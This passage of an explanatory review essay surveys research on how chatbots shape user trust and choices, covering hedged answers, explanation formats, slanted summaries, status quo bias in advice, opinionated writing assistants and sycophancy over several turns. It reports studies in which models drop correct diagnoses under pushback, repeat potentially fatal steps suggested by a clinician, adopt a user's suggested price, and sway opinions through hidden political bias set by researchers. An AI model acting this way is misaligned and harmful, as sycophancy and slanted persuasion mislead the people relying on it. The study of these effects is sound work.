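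Other research also links a human-like manner to trust. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, analysed more than 2,000 interactions between people and LLMs. Warmth predicted both trust and how human the model seemed, as did cognitive empathy, the impression that the model understood what the person was thinking. Competence predicted trust but not human-likeness. Users may therefore trust a chatbot partly because it seems warm, which is no evidence that its figure for the painting is right.

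Regular users report more of this trust. *Personality over Precision* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2025) surveyed 173 people in the US. Those who used both ChatGPT and Google every day rated ChatGPT's trustworthiness at 4.30 out of 5, compared with 3.47 among people who used only Google daily. They also saw ChatGPT as more human-like and were more inclined to agree that they would prefer it for its human-likeness despite incorrect or misleading information (3.52 against 2.72). The survey does not establish whether human-likeness makes people trust ChatGPT or whether trusting it makes them see it as more human. Frequent use does not necessarily make people more likely to believe a given text. Among the Polish participants who saw the chat format, credibility ratings were unrelated to how often they used LLMs.

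### How sure the answer sounds

A chatbot can also express more or less confidence in an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied how people interpret this expressed confidence, using experiments with 301 participants. They showed participants a quiz question with an LLM's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was correct.

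The researchers used the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well people distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the probabilities the models assigned to their answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78. These probabilities thus contained information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed little of it.

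Steyvers and colleagues then had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence rose with each step. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so realising that an answer was doubtful did not help them find a better one. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions.

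Expressions of doubt had more effect on decisions when people could look things up. Kim and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 US online workers eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources. Most also saw an AI search engine's answers, four right and four wrong. In two groups, half the AI's answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but") or in an impersonal form ("There is uncertainty, but"). The hedges appeared at random, regardless of whether the answer was right.

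| Group | Agreed with the AI | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who was wrong when the AI was wrong had given the same answer as the AI. On those questions, the error rate among everyone who saw the AI's answers was 67 per cent when it never hedged and 52 per cent when it hedged half the time in the first person. Among people without the AI, it was 35 per cent. The AI therefore added about 32 percentage points to the error rate without hedges and about 17 with them.

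The hedges seem to have worked partly by prompting people to check the answers. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet for 34 per cent of the hedged answers and 23 per cent of the others. They rated the system's trustworthiness almost the same as the group without hedges did, 3.86 against 3.90 out of 5, so the change in behaviour would not have been visible from the ratings alone.

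The data from Kim and colleagues do not settle whether first-person hedges have a stronger effect than impersonal ones, though the paper concludes that they do. Only the first-person group differed significantly from the group without hedges in agreement and accuracy, but the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other on either measure. Within each hedged group, an impersonal hedge lowered agreement with the answer containing it by about 14 points, and a first-person hedge by only 6.

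Hedges are most useful on wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which, in one condition, hedges appeared on exactly the turns where the AI was wrong. Acceptance of those turns fell from 59 to 34 per cent, while acceptance of correct turns changed little, from 79 to 74 per cent. In another condition, the hedges depended on the system's own estimate of its uncertainty, which missed some errors. People accepted those missed errors 62 per cent of the time, slightly more than the 56 per cent without any hedging. They may have taken the absence of a hedge as a sign that the system was sure.

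Ordinary chatbots have no list of their mistakes to guide when they express doubt. According to the research reviewed in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), the doubt models express in words often does not match their internal confidence. A user who relies on this wording to decide what to check will sometimes check correct answers and miss errors.

### The length and format of explanations

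A long explanation can make an answer more convincing without helping people judge whether the answer is right. Steyvers and colleagues compared long explanations, short ones and bare statements such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". For one of their models, the typical lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words. People had more confidence in answers with short explanations than in bare statements, and the most confidence in answers with long explanations. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements).

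Explanations do not always increase confidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' confidence in their own decisions averaged 5.78 out of 7 without an explanation, and 5.70 or 5.78 with one, depending on its type. They were more confident when the AI's certainty was high. These results may differ from Steyvers's partly because Steyvers measured confidence in the AI's answer.

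The structure of an explanation may matter more than its length. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with scans. One group worked without an LLM. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

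Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without an LLM, 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis, and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the list. The list averaged about 209 words and the step-by-step reasoning about 189, so length does not explain the 9.7-point difference.

The formats also differed in how often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis. They did so in about 30 per cent of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 25 to 31 per cent with a single diagnosis. With the list, they gave the model's top diagnosis in 63 per cent of cases where that diagnosis was wrong but the explanation was correct, and in 80 per cent where both were wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete and discourage doctors from thinking of a sixth. Step-by-step reasoning gives them something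 to check against the scan.

This comparison has a weakness, because the groups saw different numbers of wrong diagnoses from GPT-4, on different cases. The model was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 per cent when it gave a single diagnosis. When it gave a list, its top diagnosis was right in 65 per cent. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after the researchers adjusted for whether the output was correct. It was no longer statistically significant when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, although that excluded many of the cases where the model's help could matter most.

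### Choices at the end of a demanding chat

A conversation may also affect a decision when the chatbot gives no advice, because following the conversation takes attention. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) tested this with 1,648 people and six choices from classic experiments. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o mini and followed a structured script.

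Before making the choice, some participants answered easy questions, such as whether they liked pop music. Others had to compare performers by number of shows, pay and ratings, with each performer described in terms of earlier ones, and then remember the last performer's details. The second group found its task much more mentally demanding.

Three of the choices tested framing effects, in which describing an option differently changes what people choose. The researchers wrote the descriptions in advance, so the experiment did not examine framing from a model's own wording. The other three choices tested status quo bias, in which people prefer an option because it is presented as the current arrangement.

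Pilli and Nallur measured the effects with Cohen's *h*, which compares two proportions, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

If half the people choose an option under one description, an *h* of 0.21 means about 60 per cent choose it under the other, and an *h* of 0.73 means about 83 per cent do.

| Choice | Bias tested | *h* after the easy chat | *h* after the demanding chat |
|---|---|---|---|
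| Two plans with different risks | Framing | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| Car or public transport | Framing | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Restaurants, with distance in miles or minutes | Framing | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Dividing a budget | Status quo | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Job offers from colleges | Status quo | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Investments | Status quo | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The framing effects on the risky plans and transport were more than twice as large after the demanding chat as after the easy one. The effect for restaurants was not significant after either chat. Status quo bias was clear for budgets and jobs whichever chat came first, but absent for investments. Mental effort seems to have strengthened some framing effects but not status quo bias.

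The two versions of the transport choice differed in information as well as framing, because only one mentioned environmental sustainability. The figures are also less certain than the published confidence intervals suggest. For transport after the easy chat, the interval for *h* (0.02 to 0.43) excludes zero, but the reported p-value of 0.388 is far from significant. If the intervals are too narrow, the increases after the demanding chat are also less certain.

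The experiment also does not show that people are more biased in a chat than on a questionnaire, since no group made the same choices on a questionnaire. The original transport study, which did not use this chatbot, found an *h* of 0.68, larger than the effect after either chat. The demanding chat also required people to remember details while they chose, a heavier burden than most chatbot conversations impose.

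## Do the model's wording and selection of facts change what users choose?

A chatbot can influence a choice without stating anything false, because every summary or recommendation leaves out some facts and presents the rest in a particular order and tone. Experiments show that people's choices and opinions shift when an LLM's text is strongly slanted. It is less certain how often ordinary chatbots produce text that slanted, because in most of these experiments the researchers added the slant themselves or selected the most slanted examples.

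Suppose the woman with the flat is thinking of buying a paint sprayer, and a customer has left this (invented) review:

> It painted a bedroom in 40 minutes and left an even finish. The nozzle clogged twice, and cleaning it took an hour. I have done three rooms and will keep it, but for a single room I would use a roller.

A chatbot could summarise it like this:

> It paints a bedroom in 40 minutes and leaves an even finish. After three rooms, the reviewer is keeping it, though cleaning takes a while.

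Or like this:

> The nozzle clogged twice, and cleaning took an hour, longer than painting the bedroom. For a single room, the reviewer would use a roller.

Every statement in both summaries is true. The favourable one omits the clogged nozzle, and the unfavourable one omits the even finish and the reviewer's decision to keep the sprayer. Each opens with a point that supports its overall impression. "A while" makes the hour of cleaning sound short, and "longer than painting the bedroom" makes it sound long.

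If the woman asks what to buy, the chatbot can also present one option as the default. "Get the sprayer unless you're painting only one room" and "Use a roller unless you're painting several rooms" amount to the same advice, but each makes a different tool the default.

Strictly, a framing effect requires the same facts in different words. The two pieces of advice meet that condition, but the two summaries don't, because they contain different facts. Someone who reads only one summary and follows it may be reasoning well from incomplete information.

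A model's wording changes a choice only if its output leans one way and people who read it choose differently as a result. Some studies test only the output, so they cannot show that any user's decision changed.

### How often summaries change the tone of a text

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, tested both what models write and what users choose. They had six models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the US broadcasters NPR and CNN. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled every original and every summary as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers then counted how often a summary's label differed from its original's.

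They also tested whether summaries favour the opening of a text, which they call primacy bias. They divided each original text into thirds and scored how close the summary was in meaning to each third. They counted a summary as favouring the opening if it scored more than 0.05 higher for the first third than for the middle third.

| Model | Tone changed, reviews | Tone changed, interviews | Favoured the opening, reviews | Favoured the opening, interviews |
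|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | 45.9% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.5% | 41.9% | 23.7% | 17.6% |

On average, the models changed the tone in 26.4 per cent of cases, and 10.1 per cent of summaries favoured the opening. The first figure is the average for reviews and interviews together, and the average for reviews alone is 22.4 per cent. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, which announced the study, mistakenly applies the 26.4 per cent figure to reviews. All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, but the two newest, Qwen and Gemma, changed the tone of interviews most often.

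Some of these changes may be labelling errors. In a check on 500 reviews, GPT-4o-mini's label matched the customer's star rating 92 per cent of the time. If it mislabelled 8 per cent of texts at random, about 15 per cent of faithful summaries would appear to have changed tone, which is close to the rates for GPT-3.5-turbo and the two Llama models on reviews. The number of false alarms is probably lower, because GPT-4o-mini probably often makes the same mistake on a review and its summary, so the labels still match. Even so, the lowest rates in the table are weak evidence of a real change.

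An earlier version of the work, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, breaks the changes down by direction for four of the models. In summaries of reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which toned down praise. In interviews, most changes were between neutral and negative, in both directions.

One of its examples is a long review of a Samsung tablet. The customer praises the price, apps and speed, complains about storage and battery life, and finally returns the tablet. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary mentions the apps and the return but leaves out the remarks that the tablet was fast, light and enjoyable most of the time. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. But returning the tablet is a fairly negative verdict, so this summary may convey the customer's view better than a balanced summary would.

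A conference reviewer objected more generally that summarising always involves choosing what to emphasise, and that the study had no human summaries for comparison. Alessa and colleagues replied that a summary of a review should preserve the writer's judgement, and that companies use LLMs at a scale human summarisers could not match. This justifies measuring changes of tone in reviews, but doesn't show whether LLMs distort more than people do. The case is weaker for interviews, because the researchers treated all parts of an interview as equally important. Another reviewer pointed out that if this were true, there would be no point in summarising one.

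The models also had to judge whether news items from after their training were true, and they hallucinated on 60 per cent of these questions. Such false statements can mislead people even when a chatbot words them neutrally.

### What shoppers chose after reading the summaries

Alessa's team tested whether altered summaries affect decisions by having 70 people read about products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. Some read original reviews that were neutral or negative. Others read LLM summaries that had turned such reviews positive. Participants said they would buy the product in 84 per cent of cases after reading a summary and in 52 per cent after reading an original. Readers of the summaries were also willing to pay 4.5 per cent more.

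The paper describes people as 32 per cent more likely to buy, but 32 is the difference in percentage points. They were about 62 per cent more likely to buy (84 per cent against 52 per cent).

The experiment is good evidence that a strongly altered summary can change a stated choice. It does not measure the effect of a typical summary, because the researchers chose extreme changes. In the four models with a breakdown, only about 4 per cent of review summaries moved from neutral or negative to positive. If each of those raised purchases by 32 points and all other summaries had no effect, the average increase would be about 1.3 points. The more common change, from positive to neutral, might reduce purchases, but the researchers did not test it.

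No one in the experiment read a short, accurate summary. Some of the gap could therefore come from brevity, since a long review gives a reader more details to worry about. The purchases were also hypothetical.

### Attempts to make summaries more faithful

Alessa and colleagues tried 18 ways of reducing these problems and found none that worked in all cases. Without any intervention, 14.5 per cent of Llama-3-8B's summaries of Amazon reviews changed the tone of the original, and 7.0 per cent favoured its opening.

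The most obvious remedy is to tell the model to be unbiased, cover the whole text and keep its sentiment. With that instruction, 15.2 per cent of summaries changed the text's tone and 22.9 per cent favoured its opening. On interviews, the same kind of instruction reduced changes of tone slightly, from 21.9 to 21.0 per cent.

Another method summarised each third of the review separately, in an equal number of words, and joined the results. The summaries then matched the reviews' content more closely overall, but the share favouring the opening rose to 15.1 per cent. Making the model less likely to choose negative words gave the best result for tone, but it lowered the rate of changes in tone only to 13.6 per cent, and the share favouring the opening rose to 18.4 per cent. This remedy is also odd, because suppressing negative words could make a critical review sound kinder than it was.

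### Advice that favours existing arrangements

A model's advice can also depend on which option the question presents as already in place. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo tested this with questions relevant to climate change. They evaluated 11 LLMs with nearly 55,000 prompts about policies, cars, recipes and home heating, according to the university's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026).

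The policy questions were the most tightly controlled part. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes one in which a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1 per cent. The chatbot advised against the pause. When the pause was already policy and the staffer asked whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advised keeping it.

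The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios and varied the size of the trade-off from 1 to 100 per cent in steps of one point. They presented each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one, which made 4,800 prompts. Six of the 11 models answered all of them, giving 28,800 responses. Another AI model sorted the answers, and one researcher checked a sample by hand.

The models recommended going ahead about 70 per cent of the time when the plan already existed and about 34 per cent when it was new. Only 6.2 per cent of the variation in answers came from differences between the models, so the tendency was not limited to one model. Two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

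The study also reports that the odds of a recommendation to go ahead were 7.5 times higher for existing plans. Odds compare how often something happens with how often it does not, so they exaggerate differences between common events, and the recommendation was not 7.5 times as likely. The two overall percentages give an odds ratio of about 4.5, while the reported 7.5 is an average that probably accounts for differences between scenarios.

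A gap of 36 points is large for a change in wording alone. Some preference for existing policies is reasonable, because repealing a policy takes effort and its existence suggests that somebody once considered the arguments for it, but the prompts gave no information about either.

The evidence of status quo bias was weaker outside policy. The models were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car to a user whose old car was electric, a result the researchers call tentative. Such a user probably has a charger at home and has shown that an electric car suits them, so the models may simply have been using relevant information. For recipes and home heating, the study found no strong sign of the bias. About 40 per cent of the suggested recipes were vegetarian or vegan, and 21 per cent of the heating recommendations were for heat pumps.

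The Waterloo study measured only the models' outputs, so it cannot show whether their advice changes what people do. The advice might reinforce a tendency people already have, since participants in Pilli and Nallur's scripted chats favoured existing arrangements for budgets and jobs even without advice. Wynes suggests that users ask the chatbot to make the case for doing something new, but the researchers did not test whether this helps users decide better.

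Research on moral advice has found a related pattern, again only in models' outputs. Cheung and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2025) gave LLMs and people the same moral dilemmas. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* reports that the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, even when acting might help more people, and whether or not acting would break a moral rule. The bias is described as amplified because it was stronger in the models than in people.

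The models also leaned towards answering "no", whatever the question. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a person on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model might answer "no" when asked whether to leave the call and help, and "no" again when asked whether to stay on the call. These answers contradict each other, so how a user words the question could decide the advice. As the headline suggests, this tendency probably comes from fine-tuning, the extra training that developers use to make a model behave well.

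A tendency to say "no" could also look like a preference for existing policies. In the turbine example, answering "no" both to introducing the pause and to repealing it produces the pattern that the Waterloo researchers attribute to status quo bias.

Other small details can also change the results of such tests. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's moral judgements. They conclude that earlier claims about the moral preferences of LLMs do not hold up. This instability is a problem for people seeking advice, and it also means that an estimate of a model's preference for inaction may apply only to the wording the researchers used.

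### Writing assistants with an opinion

Most evidence that slanted text affects people's opinions comes from experiments in which researchers set the slant in advance. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant that suggested text as they typed and was configured to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

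Five hundred independent judges then rated the opinions in the posts. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with an assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who wrote alone. They were also more likely to express the assistant's opinion in a survey afterwards, when it was no longer suggesting words, which suggests that they had not simply accepted convenient sentences.

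Some of the same researchers extended the work to political questions, including the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. In the survey after writing, participants' attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants had not noticed that its suggestions were biased. The final version, *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues*, appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026.

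Biased autocomplete shifted opinions by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, according to *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, a brief news summary from Particle.news. That is a meaningful change on such a short scale, but it would seldom turn a firm opponent of the death penalty into a supporter.

To test whether knowing about the bias helps people resist it, the team warned some participants before they wrote and told others afterwards. Williams-Ceci expected this to help, but she says in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that neither measure reduced the shift. The warnings may have been too general, like the notice about data quality in Greussing's experiment.

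Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions had a stronger effect than ready-written arguments, which suggests that the arguments alone do not account for the shift. The researchers propose that people partly persuade themselves when they write a view in their own text. But Particle.news reports that attitudes shifted even among people who did not accept the suggested text. If so, self-persuasion cannot be the full explanation, and reading suggestions while thinking about what to write may be enough to shift attitudes.

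These experiments leave little doubt that a biased assistant can influence its users. They don't show how often commercial writing assistants are biased in this way, because the researchers supplied the bias.

### Politically biased chatbots

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested how a chatbot's political bias affected 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats in the US. Each participant chatted with one of three versions of GPT-3.5-turbo. Hidden instructions made one version liberal and another conservative, and the third was neutral, for comparison. The researchers did not tell participants about the bias until the end.

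In one task, participants gave their opinions on two little-known topics before and after sending the chatbot 3 to 20 messages about each. Conservatives tend to support one of the topics, such as covenant marriage, which makes divorce harder, and liberals tend to support the other, such as multifamily housing.

On the topics that conservatives support, Democrats moved towards whichever side their chatbot favoured. Their odds of a larger shift in the conservative direction were about 2.7 times as high with the conservative chatbot as with the neutral one (a coefficient of 0.98). The liberal chatbot moved Democrats and Republicans the other way by similar amounts (−0.85 and −0.79). Republicans barely responded to the conservative chatbot, probably because most of them already agreed with it.

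On the topics that liberals support, the conservative chatbot strongly moved the opinions of both Democrats (coefficient 1.44) and Republicans (1.42). The liberal chatbot had no additional effect, because the neutral chatbot had already made both groups more favourable to these topics. A chatbot can therefore change people's opinions even when it isn't instructed to take a side, particularly on subjects they know little about.

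In this task, about 81 per cent of first messages asked what the topic was, and only about 6 per cent of participants asked for the chatbot's opinion. Much of the influence must have come from how the chatbots answered factual questions. However, the researchers had told the biased versions which side to favour on each topic, so their answers may have been more one-sided than an ordinary chatbot's.

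In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover funds among four areas. They proposed a budget, received the chatbot's feedback, discussed it and submitted a final version. Participants whose chatbot leaned against their own party made the largest changes. The table gives the average change in each area's share of the funds, in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

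| Area | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 (−9.0 to −2.4) | +5.0 (2.6 to 7.4) |
| Welfare | −2.7 (−4.7 to −0.8) | +3.4 (1.7 to 5.2) |
| Public safety | +3.0 (0.8 to 5.2) | −6.6 (−9.3 to −3.9) |
| Veterans' services | +5.5 (3.0 to 8.0) | −1.8 (−4.4 to 0.7) |

Participants had committed to a budget before seeing the chatbot's feedback, but they still moved several points towards the other party's priorities. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user, cannot explain these changes, because the chatbots argued against the participants' proposals. But the money was imaginary, and the researchers measured opinions and budgets immediately after the chat, so the results do not show whether the changes would last or affect a vote.

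Participants who recognised that their chatbot was biased were swayed about as much as those who did not. Those who said they knew more about AI were swayed slightly less. Fisher and colleagues did not randomly assign awareness or knowledge, so these are only correlations. People may have noticed the bias only after it had influenced them, or recognised it and still found some of the chatbot's arguments convincing.

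## What happens when user and model influence each other over several turns?

A user's question often reveals what they already think, the model's answer tends to favor that view, and the user may then take the answer as support for it. Experiments provide good evidence for each step, but less evidence that the whole loop changes what people do. In a test with real money, people who discussed a donation with an agreeable chatbot did not give significantly more or less than people who didn't discuss it.

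### The arithmetic of an echo

Suppose the neighbour is 60 per cent sure that the walls need no primer before painting, and asks the chatbot, "I can skip the primer, can't I?" The wording shows which answer the neighbour wants, and the chatbot replies that walls in good condition usually don't need primer. The neighbour takes this as a second opinion and becomes more confident. The neighbour then asks how many tins of paint to buy, "since I'm skipping the primer". Because this question treats the matter as settled, the chatbot is less likely to raise it again, and the neighbour may take its advice about paint as further agreement.

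The chatbot's first reply may restate the user's own view, and the user may mistake this for independent support. Sycophancy is one cause, but a model can also repeat the user's view because the user's words are part of the text it continues.

Bayes' rule shows how far an echo can mislead someone who mistakes it for independent agreement. A belief of 60 per cent corresponds to odds of 1.5 to 1. Agreement should multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of agreement if the belief is right divided by the chance of agreement if it is wrong. An independent source that is right 80 per cent of the time agrees with a right belief 80 per cent of the time and with a wrong one 20 per cent of the time, so the ratio is 4. The odds therefore rise to 6 to 1, or 86 per cent. Counting a second agreement the same way raises them to 24 to 1, or 96 per cent.

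But if the chatbot would have agreed either way, the ratio is 1, and the neighbour should have stayed at 60 per cent throughout instead of counting one opinion three times. Even with an honest chatbot, 96 per cent would probably be too high, because a model that makes a mistake once is likely to repeat it.

Most chatbots fall in between. One might echo the user half the time and otherwise give an independent answer that is right 80 per cent of the time. It would then agree with right beliefs 90 per cent of the time and with wrong ones 60 per cent. Because its agreement is only 1.5 times as likely when the belief is right, it should raise the neighbour's confidence only to 69 per cent. Its disagreement is as informative as an independent source's, because it never disagrees when it is echoing. An objection should therefore lower the neighbour's confidence to 27 per cent.

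### How a user's view changes the model's answer

When doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues pasted in their own diagnoses, the chatbot's lists repeated many of them. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, examined this effect on a larger scale using simulated conversations. They tested 21 variants of eight models on 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Some variants differed only in how much reasoning they did before answering. Each variant analysed a case first without a clinician's input, and then with a clinician's diagnoses and proposed next steps in the prompt, which still told it to do its own analysis.

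When the models worked alone, their lists shared at least three diagnoses with the expert clinician's in 65.8 per cent of simulations. After they saw the clinician's reasoning, that figure rose to 93.5 per cent. For next steps, it rose from 20.3 to 53.8 per cent.

Expert reasoning helped all 21 variants, raising the share of lists that included the correct final diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Part of this gain is copying, since the expert's list contained the answer. Misleading reasoning, from which the researchers had removed the correct diagnosis, significantly harmed 14 variants and lowered the share by an average of 5.4 points across all 21. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro with a high level of reasoning lost nothing.

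The misleading input also included recommendations for harmful next steps. GPT-4o repeated 78 per cent of the steps that expert raters considered potentially fatal, and Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning repeated 11 per cent. These figures count a step as repeated if it appeared in at least one of 20 runs, so they overstate how often a doctor would see one in a single conversation.

In another test, the model chose a diagnosis and a simulated clinician then argued against it. The clinician argued for the correct diagnosis if the model was wrong, and for a plausible wrong one if the model was right. The table's last column divides the first rate by the second.

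| Model | Gave up a wrong diagnosis for the right one | Gave up the right diagnosis for a wrong one | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 1.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 80B, no reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% | 1.25 |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% | about 4 |
| Qwen3 80B, with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% | 1.8 |

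Like the likelihood ratio in the neighbour's case, this ratio indicates how much it should reassure a doctor when a model switches to the doctor's view after an argument. A switch by GPT-4o should provide almost no reassurance, because it gives way whether the doctor is right or wrong. A switch by GPT-5 with reasoning is about as strong evidence as agreement from an independent source that is right 80 per cent of the time, but GPT-5 with reasoning also rejects about three-quarters of valid corrections. The ratios are approximate, because the two rates come from different simulations and depend on how good the arguments were.

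A diagnosis can turn out to be wrong, whereas many business questions have a range of defensible answers. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef asked two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, to price a premium T-shirt that cost $12 to make. When no other price was mentioned, Claude typically recommended $65 and GPT $58. In other runs, the researchers mentioned a different price and attributed it to a source, which ranged from an intern to the consulting firm McKinsey. They included this price either in the original request or in a challenge after the model's first answer, which began "Are you sure" and gave the price and its source. If the model didn't give in, they challenged it up to four more times, more assertively each time.

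The table shows how often the models adopted the suggested price exactly.

| Model and suggested price | In the original request | After one challenge | After up to five challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, $78 | 14.8% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Claude, $100 | 0.1% | 63.6% | 99.3% |
| Claude, $160 | 0% | 12.6% | 83.4% |
| GPT, $70 | 7.0% | 32.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT, $90 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| GPT, $160 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

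Suggested prices swayed Claude much more after it had answered than before. In one run it recommended $48, was told that an intern had suggested $160, and switched to $160 with a new justification that placed the shirt in the luxury range. A manager who read only the final answer would see a reasoned case for the intern's price. But even Claude never accepted $1,000, and it accepted $10, which is below cost, in only 13 per cent of conversations.

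GPT's figures partly reflect the strict measure. When the original request mentioned $70, GPT chose exactly $70 in 7 per cent of runs but came within $2 of it in 85 per cent. A plausible price therefore easily anchored GPT, but it was much harder than Claude to push towards an implausible one.

A number can also shift a model's estimate even when nobody recommends it as the answer. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, gave 11 models a version of the classic anchoring experiment. For instance, they asked whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then how many it has. Other questions included an irrelevant number, such as a slot machine result. They counted a question as anchored if the shift was both statistically significant and large, which for the fjord type meant an anchoring index above 0.4. The models were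 anchored on 22 to 61 per cent of questions. The two reasoning models had the lowest rates, at 22 and 25 per cent, but none of the 11 models is recent as of late 2026.

*Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (Owusu and Feldman, 2026) tested six small open models on 50 questions, using irrelevant numbers as anchors. The more strongly a model favoured one answer at the outset, the less the anchor moved it. After adjusting for this confidence, whether the model was right made no difference to how well it resisted. A user who tests a chatbot by suggesting another figure may therefore learn how confident it is, but not whether it is right.

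Words in a prompt can sway a model's answers much as numbers can. In *User Influence and Model Vulnerability*, Belcheva and Ermakova (2026) asked several models 790 questions about common misconceptions. Accuracy shifted most when the prompt appealed to an authority, referred to recent information or stated the user's own belief. The order of the answers had less effect.

### How the model's earlier answers persist

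A model's own earlier answers also become part of the conversation and influence what it writes next. Researchers can study this influence by deleting the model's first answer and seeing what changes, because the model's only record of the conversation is the text it is given. The same effect is harder to study in people because they remember the answers they have given.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which a model chose between two latitudes for a city, received advice presented as coming from another LLM of stated accuracy, and chose again. Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, changed its answer 32.5 per cent of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1 per cent when it was visible. It never changed its answer when the first answer was visible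 and the advice was blank. Seeing its first answer also raised its confidence in that answer, although this gave it no new information. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when they could see them.

Simple copying does not explain this. A further test used very easy questions and replaced the model's first answer with a wrong one. The model corrected it 74.5 per cent of the time, so its answers still depended on the question.

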